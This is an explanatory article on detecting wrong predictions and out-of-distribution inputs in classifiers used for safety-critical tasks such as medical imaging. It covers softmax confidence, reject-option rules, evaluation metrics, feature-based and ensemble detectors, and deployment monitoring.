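# Failure detection and out-of-distribution detection as preconditions for using AI in safety-critical tasks

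## Why a deployed model can be wrong without any warning

Most machine learning models return a prediction for every input, however poor the basis for it (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*). Failure detection and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection both address this problem. Failure detection flags, while the model is in use, predictions that are likely to be wrong. OOD detection flags inputs unlike the data on which the model was trained. Interest in both is strongest where mistakes have serious consequences, as in automated driving and medical diagnosis.

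Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort chest X-rays into three categories: no abnormality, pneumonia and collapsed lung. The model receives three images. In the first, the patient moved during the exposure, and the blur hides a collapsed lung. The second is sharp and typical of the hospital's archive, but it shows pneumonia so faint that radiologists might disagree about it. The third shows tuberculosis, a disease absent from the training data. The model labels each image "no abnormality" with a probability of about 0.94.

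All three answers are wrong. A tester would discover this by comparing them with the ground truth, the correct answer for each input. In the clinic, nobody has the ground truth yet, and a probability of 0.94 gives no reason to look again. A wrong prediction that gets through because nothing flagged it is a silent failure. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes deployed vision systems as accepting confident predictions automatically and holding back only the uncertain ones, so silent failures are a risk in ordinary use.

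### Logits and softmax

The X-ray model is a classifier: it assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Inside a neural network of this kind, successive layers reduce the image to a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features, and the final layer combines the features into one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so a further step, the softmax function, converts the logits into probabilities. For K classes with logits z_1 to z_K, the probability of class k is

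p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)).

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to one. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 for the three X-ray categories become probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The largest of these, called the maximum softmax probability, is the simplest confidence score. A confidence score is a number attached to a prediction that should be high when the prediction is correct and low when it is wrong.

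Softmax is used for a good reason. Under the usual training objective, which penalizes a network for giving the right class a low probability, its output estimates how probable each class is given the input. But the estimate assumes that the input belongs to one of the K classes. The formula has no term for "none of these", so the probabilities of the K classes must sum to 1 even when none of them is correct. Subtracting 10 from every logit in the example gives −6, −9 and −10 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An image with weak evidence for every category can therefore receive the same 0.936 as an image with strong evidence for one. The maximum probability can fall as low as 1/K, but only if all the logits are equal, and training on the K classes does not specifically teach a network to produce equal logits for an input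 outside those classes.

The exponential also magnifies small differences. Raising the top logit from 4 to 5 lifts its probability from 0.936 to 0.976. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that when a network trained on handwritten digits was given random noise, its top class received a probability of 91% on average. With more natural inputs, the problem may come from the model's features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained only to separate cars from trucks. It may confidently label a dog "truck" if the features that separate trucks from cars also match some features of the dog.

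Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that networks built from ReLU units can become almost certain of their predictions on inputs far from the training data. A ReLU unit, a very common component, passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear, up to a constant, within each. As an input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the factor, and the top probability approaches one. This happens for almost every starting input, under a mild condition on the network's weights. However, the theorem does not directly cover images, as Hein and colleagues note, because pixel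 values have an upper limit.

The theorem may overstate how much this matters in practice. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, found that softmax confidence often drops on unfamiliar images. They attribute this to deep networks filtering for the features that distinguish their training classes. Unfamiliar images tend to activate those features weakly or in odd combinations, which lowers the top probability. Where softmax confidence failed on their benchmarks, overlap between the features of unfamiliar and training images was more to blame than the runaway extrapolation Hein and colleagues describe. The dog in the truck class is an example of this overlap.

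### Kinds of distribution shift

The training distribution is the process that generated the training examples, including the particular hospitals, scanners, patients, streets and weather they came from. The test distribution is the process that generates the inputs on which people later evaluate or use the model. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the training distribution and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. Accuracy measured on held-out training data applies in the clinic or on the road only to the extent that the two distributions match.

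The model misclassified the X-ray with faint pneumonia even though the image is in-distribution. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth et al., 2022) lists several causes of such errors, including missing evidence in the image and a poorly fitted model. These errors remain even if the world does not change after training.

Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look that leaves the correct label among the known classes. The blurred X-ray is an example, because it still shows a collapsed lung. A lane-marking detector trained in one city and used in another also faces covariate shift, since the paint, road surfaces and light differ but the task is still to detect lane markings. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) produced covariate shifts by blurring, distorting, brightening and darkening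 medical images. In one instance, brightening alone made a photograph of a malignant skin lesion look paler and smoother, like a benign one, and the classifier failed silently.

Sub-class shift is the special case in which a new variety of a known class appears. For example, a vehicle detector trained with only box trucks as examples of trucks may encounter a loaded logging truck. Bungert and colleagues trained a classifier to label skin lesions benign or malignant, leaving one benign and one malignant variety out of the training data, and then tested it on those two. They removed the least confident predictions one by one, measured the error rate among the rest at each step, and averaged those rates. With maximum softmax probability as the confidence score, the average was about 0.5% without any shift and 49% on the withheld varieties, roughly what guessing would give. In a parallel test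 on lung nodules, it rose only from 6.7% to 12%. How much harm sub-class shift does evidently depends on how closely the new variety resembles the wrong class.

Jaeger and colleagues use "sub-class shift" more broadly, to include a change of scanner or hospital. This has some merit, because a new site can bring both different equipment and a different look for a known disease. Both happened when Bungert and colleagues kept one New York cancer center's images out of training and tested on them. Some of the center's malignant lesions were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training set, and the classifier labeled them benign with high confidence.

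New-class shift occurs when a model receives inputs whose correct label is not among those it can assign. Examples include the tuberculosis X-ray and the dog shown to the car-and-truck model. Greater robustness cannot help, because every label available to the model is wrong. Researchers distinguish "near" cases, such as another lung disease, from "far" ones, such as a knee X-ray sent to the chest model by mistake. Much of the OOD literature covers only new-class shift, and researchers disagree about whether detecting it is a fair stand-in for detecting failures.

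### True alarms, false alarms and AUROC

A detector that flags predictions is itself a classifier. A flag is a true alarm if the prediction was wrong and a false alarm if it was correct. An unflagged prediction is either correct or a silent failure. If a model mislabels 50 of 1,000 X-rays and the detector flags 100 predictions, including 40 of the 50 failures, its precision (the share of alarms that are true) is 40% and its recall (the share of failures it catches) is 80%. The other 10 failures go undetected, and clinicians unnecessarily check 60 of the 950 correct predictions, a false-alarm rate of 6.3%.

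Accuracy is a poor way to score such a detector. One that never raised an alarm would be useless, even though it would be right about 950 of the 1,000 predictions. Missed failures and false alarms are also both harmful. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fire and smoke detection, where a missed fire is a direct danger and frequent alarms over fog or steam erode users' trust.

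Precision and recall depend on the rejection threshold, the confidence score below which the system withholds a prediction. Raising it increases recall and usually the number of false alarms. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers plot recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case outranks a randomly chosen negative one. For failure detection, that is the chance that a random failure has a lower confidence score than a random correct prediction. For example, if two failures have scores of 0.60 and 0.95, and three correct predictions have 0.70, 0.90 and 0.99, four of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 67%. Random scores give 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Papers differ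 over whether "positive" means a failure or a correct prediction. Reversing the roles along with the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged but changes precision and recall, so readers have to check which convention a paper uses.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a confidence score can be misleading as a probability and still rank inputs well. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment with random noise, the digit classifier's average confidence on the noise was 91%, yet the AUROC for telling noise from digits was 90% because real digits usually scored even higher. Pearce and colleagues report AUROCs between 75% and 99% for softmax confidence in OOD detection across a range of datasets and networks.

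Rounding can also disrupt the ranking. Very high confidence scores differ only many digits after the decimal point, and a computer may round them all to exactly 1. Jaeger and colleagues found that standard 32-bit arithmetic did this to 82% of the predictions of a vision transformer classifying images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class photo collection. The AUROC for detecting its failures was 86%, compared with 95% in 64-bit arithmetic.

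A failure detector can have a high AUROC even when most of its alarms are false. Failures are rare in a good model, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained an AUROC of 97% for detecting the errors of a handwritten-digit classifier that misclassified 1.7% of the test images. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, was 48%. That is far above the 1.7% that a random detector would achieve, but a clinician using a detector with this precision would find that, on average, about half of its alarms were false.

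### From check readers to two research fields

The idea that a machine should sometimes decline to answer is older than most of machine learning. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957, reprinted in IEEE Press' *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977), Chow, who worked at the Burroughs Corporation, designed a reader with one channel for each character and an extra channel for rejection. It was meant for business documents such as checks, with numerals printed in magnetic ink, and Chow considered undetected errors the most serious concern. The design therefore penalized a misreading more than a rejection, and a rejection more than a correct reading. The resulting rule, as stated in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), is to reject an input when the probability of its most probable class falls below a threshold. Later work, surveyed by Hendrickx and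 colleagues, separated rejection for ambiguity, where the model cannot reliably tell the classes apart, from rejection for novelty, where the input is too unlike the training examples.

Hendrycks and Gimpel brought the two problems together for modern neural networks. They tested a single score, the maximum softmax probability, on both misclassified and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs in vision, language and speech. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Later researchers tended to work on only one of the two problems. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) sought to widen the gap in softmax scores between in-distribution and OOD images. In their headline result, the share of OOD images wrongly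 accepted fell from 34.7% to 4.3%, with the detector set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. By 2022, Jaeger and colleagues had counted four research fields that shared the stated goal of catching a classifier's failures, each with its own metrics and baselines. In 2026, Li, Sha and colleagues found that OOD detection and failure prediction were still largely separate, and in October of that year Shin and Kim were still comparing their new failure detector with the maximum softmax probability.

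## What it means to detect a wrong prediction without the right answer

Chow's check reader and Shin and Kim's detector are almost seventy years apart, but each combines a classifier with a rule for withholding some of its answers. Jaeger and colleagues write this arrangement as a pair of functions. The classifier m maps an input x to a predicted class m(x), and the confidence score g maps x to a number. The system outputs m(x) if g(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a rejection threshold, and rejects x otherwise.

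The failure label y_f is 1 if the prediction m(x) differs from the ground truth y, and 0 if they match.

Because y_f depends on y, a hospital can work out y_f only for X-rays with confirmed diagnoses. It can use those X-rays to design g, choose τ and test both. For a new patient, the hospital has only x.

*DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two probabilities of error. The true probability is 1 − P(m(x) | x), where P(m(x) | x) is the share of inputs exactly like x whose correct label is the model's prediction, m(x). The model's estimate replaces P with the softmax probability. For the three X-rays that the model misread, that estimate was only about 0.06. Without the correct label, a detector can only estimate how likely a prediction is to be wrong, and even a perfect estimate lets some errors through. If 5% of the predictions on a certain kind of image are wrong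 and the system accepts them all, those 5% are silent failures.

### Chow's rule

How likely an error has to be before rejection is worthwhile depends on what errors and rejections cost. Suppose that accepting a wrong prediction costs 1, accepting a correct one costs nothing, and rejecting costs c, perhaps for a radiologist's time. Let p be the true probability of the predicted class. Accepting then costs (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p on average, while rejecting always costs c. Accepting is the cheaper choice when 1 − p ≤ c, or

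p ≥ 1 − c.

The most probable class minimizes 1 − p, so the best policy, known as Chow's rule, is to predict that class and accept the prediction only if its probability is at least 1 − c.

With c = 0.1, one silent failure is as bad as ten rejections, and the threshold for p is 0.9. For 1,000 images with p = 0.85, accepting every prediction produces about 150 errors, for a loss of about 150, while sending all the images to a radiologist gives a loss of 100. If p were 0.95, accepting would give a loss of about 50, and rejecting would still give 100.

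For two classes, the rule divides the inputs into three bands. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with c = 0.2, where the system predicts "positive" if the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, "negative" if it is below 0.2, and rejects in between. The exact probability within a band doesn't matter, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. If c is above 0.5, a two-class system should never reject, because the more likely class is correct at least half the time.

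Errors are rarely all equally harmful. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general rule, which replaces 1 − p with the expected loss of the prediction. Suppose an X-ray has true probabilities of 0.936 for no abnormality, 0.047 for pneumonia and 0.017 for a collapsed lung, and the model answers "no abnormality". If missing pneumonia has a loss of 1 and missing a collapsed lung has a loss of 5, the expected loss is 0.047 × 1 + 0.017 × 5 = 0.132. With c = 0.1, the system should reject this prediction, even though it is almost 94% likely to be right.

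Costs may also be hard to compare, as with a radiologist's hours and a patient's health. A hospital could instead set a maximum selective risk (the error rate among accepted predictions) and accept as many inputs as that allows. Or it could fix the coverage (the share of inputs whose predictions it accepts) and make the selective risk as low as possible. Franc and colleagues proved that the same kind of rule solves both of these problems and Chow's. The rule accepts predictions whose expected cost is below a cutoff and may accept or reject at random those exactly at the cutoff. This holds for any fixed classifier, however poor. A confidence score can therefore work well just by putting inputs in the right order, provided that someone uses labeled data to find the cutoff.

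Chow's rule needs the true probability that a prediction is correct, and substituting the raw softmax probability is risky. *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes an image classifier whose maximum softmax probability averaged 98.1% on 1,000 images, although only 92.4% of its predictions were correct. A threshold of 0.9 on that classifier's raw output would probably accept many predictions that Chow's rule would reject if it had the true probabilities.

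### Why a perfect detector would be a better classifier

Suppose the X-ray model had only two classes, "normal" and "abnormal", and a detector flagged all its wrong answers and no others. Switching every flagged answer to the other label would then produce a perfect classifier. A perfect failure detector for a two-class model is therefore as hard to build as a perfect model.

Real detectors are useful because rejecting a prediction requires less evidence than correcting it. In the example from the previous section, a model mislabeled 50 of 1,000 X-rays, and its detector flagged 100 predictions, 40 of them wrong. If that model had two classes, switching all 100 answers would correct 40 and make 60 wrong, raising total errors from 50 to 70. Rejecting the same 100 leaves 10 errors among 900 accepted predictions, a selective risk of 1.1%.

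In a two-class task, switching to the other class after each alarm helps only if more than half of the alarms are true. A model that makes the best possible use of its input always chooses a class with at least a 50% chance of being right. No detector working from the same input can then find a group of predictions that are mostly wrong, so at least half of its alarms will be false in the long run.

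The argument fails with more than two classes because ruling out one answer no longer identifies the correct one. If the three-class X-ray model wrongly outputs "no abnormality", a perfect detector leaves both pneumonia and collapsed lung as possibilities. With 1,000 classes, 999 possibilities remain. A classifier could thus have a perfect detector and still be wrong on 40% of inputs, all of which would go to a human.

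A related argument does extend to any number of classes, but it concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) considers a detector that accepts the original image with the right label and, for any alteration up to size ε, either rejects the altered image or labels it correctly. Given an image altered by at most ε/2, one could search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts. The search must succeed because the original is among them, and any image it finds is within ε of the original, so the detector labels it correctly. This search would take far too long in practice, but its existence is still a reason to doubt any detector that seems much more robust than the best classifiers. The proof does not cover natural errors, such as those on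 faint pneumonia.

For errors in general, Granese and colleagues derived a limit on how well any detector can perform. The share of correct predictions that a detector rejects plus the share of errors that it misses is at least 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between the distribution of inputs that lead to correct predictions and the distribution of inputs that lead to errors. This distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

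Suppose a detector's only input is whether an image is blurred. If 80% of failures and 10% of correct predictions come from blurred images, d is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the two error rates must add up to at least 0.3. Rejecting every blurred image achieves this limit, because it rejects 10% of correct predictions and misses 20% of failures. A detector could do better only if it had information about some other difference between failures and correct predictions.

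### Ambiguous inputs and gaps in learning

The X-ray with faint pneumonia and the one with tuberculosis present different problems for a detector. If the first image does not show whether the patient has pneumonia, even the best possible classifier will be wrong on some images like it. The tuberculosis may be plain to a radiologist, but the model never learned about the disease. Researchers often call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) explains that adding training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

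Softmax confidence is better suited to ambiguous inputs than to unfamiliar ones. If 60% of the training images that look a certain way show pneumonia, training pushes the model toward a probability of 0.6, and a threshold of 0.9 rejects the prediction. Training does not similarly adjust the model's probabilities for a disease absent from the training data, so they come from the same incomplete learning that caused the error.

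Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measured how these causes keep real detectors from matching a perfect one. For a model with 95% accuracy, a perfect detector would accept every correct prediction before accepting any wrong one. If it had to accept 98% of inputs, it would let in some errors, and accuracy on the accepted inputs would be 0.95 / 0.98, or 96.9%. They proved that the gap between this ideal and a real system's accuracy is no larger than the sum of several terms. These include ambiguity in the accepted inputs, the distance between the model and the best possible classifier, and ranking error (the accuracy lost because the score puts inputs in the wrong order). Measuring on a finite test set adds a term for chance variation, and distribution shift and imperfect training contribute further slack.

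Each term has a different remedy. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which uses the same decomposition, finds that stronger networks reduce the model's distance from the best classifier and that scores using the network's features reduce ranking error. A larger network often reduces both terms, so it can be hard to tell which one produced a given gain. Rabanser and Papernot also recommend collecting repeated labels, which should help when annotators made mistakes but cannot restore detail to a blurred image.

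Calibration, a popular remedy, does little to close the gap. It adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often the model is right, but the usual methods stretch or compress the whole scale with little or no change to how the inputs rank. A wrong prediction that ranked above a correct one usually still does. To catch it, a detector needs a score that contains different information.

### Scores from the classifier's output

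Maximum softmax probability requires no extra training and almost no computation. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that careful evaluations have rarely found that more elaborate scores detect failures better.

DOCTOR, the method of Granese and colleagues, uses all the softmax probabilities instead of only the largest. Its main score is

1 − (p_1² + p_2² + … + p_K²),

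which is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the model's probabilities would differ. A high value means that the model is uncertain. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 give 0.48, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.56, so DOCTOR treats the latter prediction as less certain. Maximum softmax probability treats them the same. With two classes, the smaller probability is fixed once the larger one is known, and both scores must put inputs in the same order.

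The extra information helped little. Granese and colleagues report an AUROC on CIFAR-10 of 94.0% for DOCTOR and 93.8% for maximum softmax probability. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 87.0% and 86.9%. Results improved more when they used the network's gradients to alter each image slightly before scoring it. With the threshold set to reject 95% of failures, DOCTOR also rejected 17.9% of correct CIFAR-10 predictions without this alteration and 13.9% with it.

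Some of the larger differences in their results cannot come from one method using better information than another. A second version of DOCTOR compares 1 − p with a multiple of p, where p is the maximum softmax probability. This is algebraically the same as putting a threshold on p, so the two should have identical AUROCs. Yet on CIFAR-10, with unaltered images, the reported AUROC is 68.5% for this version of DOCTOR and 93.8% for the threshold on p. On a set of Amazon fashion reviews, DOCTOR's is higher, at 89.7% compared with 87.4%. Rounding or the choice of thresholds to test probably explains both gaps.

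Dadalto and colleagues point out a deeper weakness in DOCTOR and in entropy, another common measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Both indicate low uncertainty when a model is confidently wrong, because nearly all the probability is on one class. They also don't depend on which classes the probability is spread over. In *ShiftGuard*'s experiment, the two most common errors were labeling a dog as a cat (67 images) and a cat as a dog (66). If that classifier outputs "cat", a remaining 3% on "dog" is presumably more worrying than 3% on "automobile".

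Dadalto and colleagues therefore developed Rel-U, which learns a weight for each pair of classes from examples of correct and wrong predictions. DOCTOR is the special case in which all pairs have the same weight. Rel-U needs a few hundred to a few thousand labeled examples. It had the best result in 11 of 20 experiments at a single demanding threshold, but the methods had similar AUROC.

None of these scores reflects anything that the softmax output leaves out. If a typical healthy chest and a case of tuberculosis have different features but the same logits, no formula applied to the logits can separate them.

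### Scores from the classifier's features

A classifier's features may contain evidence that its prediction is wrong. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), Corbière, Thome and colleagues trained a second network to estimate, from these features, the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. If this probability is above 1/2, no other class can have a higher one, so the prediction is correct. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must have a higher one, since K probabilities that sum to 1 cannot all be below 1/K, and the prediction is wrong. Between these values, the prediction may be right or wrong. With three classes, for example, a true-class probability of 0.40 is the highest if the others are 0.35 and 0.25, but not if one of them is 0.55.

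The true class is unknown when the classifier is in use, so the second network, ConfidNet, learns to estimate the probability the classifier assigns to that class. Corbière and colleagues froze the classifier and attached five new layers to its features. They trained these layers to minimize the squared error of the estimate on the classifier's training images, for which they knew the true class. They then adjusted a separate copy of the layers that produce the features, so the classifier's predictions did not change.

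ConfidNet improved only modestly on maximum softmax probability. On CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC from 91.5% to 92.1% and the area under the precision-recall curve for errors from 45% to 50%. Classifiers make few errors on their own training images, so ConfidNet has few to learn from. The CIFAR-100 classifier was right on 96% of its training images but only 66% of validation images. Training ConfidNet on images held out from the classifier makes the errors more realistic but leaves fewer images to learn from. When Corbière and colleagues held out a tenth of the data, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 57% to 33% for a small digit classifier and barely changed for CIFAR-100.

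With two classes, an exact estimate of the true class's probability would reveal the correct answer, so ConfidNet can succeed only to the extent that the features contain evidence the classifier did not use. ConfidNet also learns from the same images as the classifier. If none of them shows tuberculosis, it has not been trained to give a tuberculosis X-ray a low score and may fail to do so.

A detector can also measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. Two recent papers reached opposite conclusions about whether this helps. *ShiftGuard* (November 2026) found that maximum softmax probability, entropy and a mixture of the two were almost equally good at ranking errors. Adding feature distance to the mixture made the ranking worse, lowering the AUROC from 92.3% to 88.1% and raising the selective risk, averaged over all levels of coverage, by about 59%.

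Shin and Kim's detector, CANARY (October 2026), also adds a distance to maximum softmax probability, but it first removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most, on the theory that the classifier's output already reflects them. It then measures how far what remains of an image's features lies from the same part of the features of correctly classified training images in the predicted class. It combines this distance with the softmax score, using a weight tuned on validation data. In 385 tests under distribution shift, across five networks, CANARY ranked predictions at least as well as softmax alone in 382, and the three losses were within random variation.

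Shin and Kim's analysis may explain the disagreement. They found that comparing an input with its predicted class, rather than with all the training data, raised the AUROC of the distance score alone by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the distance with softmax, the gain shrank to about 0.2 points because the softmax score already contained most of the information. A distance can therefore look informative by itself but add mostly noise to a combined score. CANARY's tuned weight limits the damage because it can reduce an unhelpful distance's influence almost to nothing.

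CANARY also helps little where softmax already works well. It raised AUROC by 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points for two versions of the same network that differed in the quality of their softmax scores. The largest gains came on naturally unusual photographs, which softmax ranks less reliably.

### Second opinions

A system can also compare the predictions of several networks to see whether they agree. An ensemble is a group of networks trained from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that takes less computation. It runs one network repeatedly on the same input, each time with a different random selection of units switched off.

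Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble can help separate ambiguous inputs from gaps in learning. Suppose two X-rays each receive average probabilities of 0.5 for pneumonia and 0.5 for a collapsed lung. A score that uses only these averages would be the same for both. For one X-ray, every network outputs 0.5 and 0.5, which suggests that the image is ambiguous. For the other, half the networks give pneumonia a probability of 0.95 and half give it 0.05. The training data evidently did not settle how to classify such an image, so the networks learned to classify it differently.

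Corbière and colleagues tested the entropy of averaged dropout predictions. Its AUROC was slightly higher than maximum softmax probability's on CIFAR-10 (92.1% against 91.5%) and slightly lower on photos of house numbers (92.9% against 93.2%). Rabanser and Papernot report better results for combining diverse models, which narrowed the gap to a perfect detector more than calibration did.

However, the members of an ensemble usually share training data and design, so they can make the same mistakes. If every malignant lesion in the training set is dark, all the networks may learn that pale lesions are benign and agree on the wrong answer when a pale lesion is malignant.

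A system can detect some wrong predictions without knowing the right answer by comparing the outputs of two models, but this works less well when the models make the same errors. Suppose two classifiers are each wrong on 5% of inputs, and the system rejects an input whenever they disagree. If their errors are statistically independent, both are wrong on only 0.25% of inputs, so at most 0.25% of inputs produce an undetected error. If half of each model's errors fall on the same inputs and the wrong answers match, the rate is 2.5%. If the second model always gives the same output as the first, the rate remains 5%.

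Checking a prediction with a separate algorithm is not always more reliable than using the classifier's own confidence. Corbière and colleagues tested an older method, Trust Score, which compares an input with the nearest training examples. It divides the distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by the distance to the predicted class, so a high value supports the prediction. Trust Score performed slightly better than maximum softmax probability with a small digit classifier but worse on CIFAR-10, where its AUROC was 88.5%, compared with 91.5% for maximum softmax probability. On road scenes, Trust Score reached 68.3% and maximum softmax probability 84.4%, but Trust Score needed so much computation there that Corbière and colleagues used only a small sample of the training pixels. They suspect that distances become less meaningful when inputs have many dimensions.

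Different sensors are more likely to make independent errors, since glare that blinds a camera need not affect radar. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) studies networks that combine several modalities, or types of input, and gives each modality its own classifier alongside the combined one. Wrong predictions were much more likely than correct ones to show "confidence degradation", a loss of confidence when the network combines the modalities. The classifiers still share some blind spots. If none has a label for tuberculosis, none can give the right answer, and detecting the error depends on their being wrong in different ways.

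### Noticing that a model has deteriorated

Each of the scores above applies to a single prediction. A hospital also needs to know whether its model has become less accurate overall, perhaps because the patients have changed. This is in some ways easier, because the hospital can pool evidence from many inputs even if each one is inconclusive. But many changes in the data are harmless, and a monitor that flagged them all would be a nuisance.

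*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a monitor designed to react only to harmful changes. The reasoning is similar to that behind ensembles. If several models fit the training data equally well but disagree about new inputs, some of them must be wrong there, and the training data cannot show which. A rise in disagreement therefore suggests that the deployed model may be making more errors.

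D3M uses a network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over logits for each input, instead of fixed logits. Sampling from that distribution gives many alternative sets of predictions with little extra computation. For calibration, D3M takes a batch of held-out inputs from the training distribution and measures how often each alternative set differs from the model's ordinary predictions. It records the highest rate of disagreement, then repeats the process with many other batches. The recorded rates show how much disagreement to expect when inputs still come from the training distribution.

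In use, D3M repeats the calculation on a batch of new, unlabeled inputs. It raises an alarm if the disagreement falls in the top 10% of the recorded values, though the operator can choose a different share, α. At the 10% setting, a batch has about a 10% chance of causing a false alarm if the data have not changed. D3M does not need to keep the training data, which may include private patient records.

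Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where a shift is known to reduce accuracy: heart disease records from different hospitals, a new version of the CIFAR-10 test set, and tissue slides from different hospitals. The table shows the share of batches for which D3M and Detectron correctly raised an alarm. Detectron is an earlier method that needs the training data and further training during use.

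| Data | Method | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| New CIFAR-10 test set | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Tissue slides | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |

Detectron detected more than D3M in six of the nine comparisons, so on these figures D3M's main advantage is convenience. D3M's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points on the heart disease records with batches of 50. One hospital's monitor might therefore work well while another's misses most of the deterioration.

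Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on a model trained on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. They followed the model in half-year steps. The patients' data changed over time but the model's accuracy hardly did, and D3M raised few alarms. According to their project page, methods that measure only changes in the data flagged these changes heavily. In another test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients over 85. Accuracy fell, and D3M raised more alarms as the share of older patients grew.

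D3M cannot replace a confidence score for individual predictions, because it needs a full batch and its alarm does not identify which patients received wrong predictions. A single tuberculosis case among 50 ordinary X-rays would probably not raise the disagreement enough to trigger an alarm.

D3M's mathematical guarantees apply to an idealized version with two classes, and they require a well-trained model. If the alternative models already disagree with the deployed model as much on familiar data as on new data, the chance of detecting real deterioration can drop to roughly the false-alarm rate, no matter how large the batch is. The guarantees also assume that the correct label for a given input stays the same. If a hospital adopted a stricter definition of pneumonia, some of the model's answers would become wrong, but D3M couldn't detect this because the X-rays would look the same as before.

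## How a failure detector is measured and its threshold set

Suppose a model is right on 90% of X-rays and gives every prediction a confidence of 90%. It is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches its accuracy. But no threshold can separate its errors from its correct predictions, because they all have the same score. Since ties count as half, its AUROC for detecting failures (failure AUROC) is 50%, no better than random scores.

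Now suppose an equally accurate model assigns 99% confidence to every correct answer and 98% to every wrong one. A threshold of 98.5% catches every error without a false alarm, even though the model's average confidence is 98.9%, almost nine points above its accuracy. Good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for good ranking.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. A tester groups predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of predictions in its bin. The result is 0 for the model that always reports 90% and 8.9 percentage points for the model with perfect ranking.

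Jaeger and colleagues argue that researchers should decide whether they need calibration or ranking. Ranking is enough for a system that withholds predictions below a cutoff, but a clinician who reads "80%" on a screen and acts on it needs calibration.

### Why calibration can make detection worse

Better calibration sometimes comes with a worse ranking. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested several training methods known to improve calibration, including label smoothing, mixup and focal loss. Label smoothing trains the network toward a probability somewhat below 100% for the right class. Mixup trains it on blends of two images, with their labels blended to match. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well.

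With ordinary training, a network classifying CIFAR-10 images had a failure AUROC of 90.8%. Mixup reduced its calibration error from 4.1 to 3.0 percentage points but also reduced the AUROC to 86.9%. Label smoothing reduced the AUROC to 81.9%. Focal loss reduced the calibration error to 1.6 points and left the AUROC at 90.7%. The drops in AUROC were smaller on CIFAR-100, where label smoothing reduced the same network's AUROC from 85.0% to 82.9%.

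Zhu and colleagues found that these methods fix overconfidence partly by making the network less confident when it is right. Average confidence moves closer to average accuracy, but the scores of correct predictions spread down into the range where most errors fall. With label smoothing, this overlap was clear in the distribution of scores.

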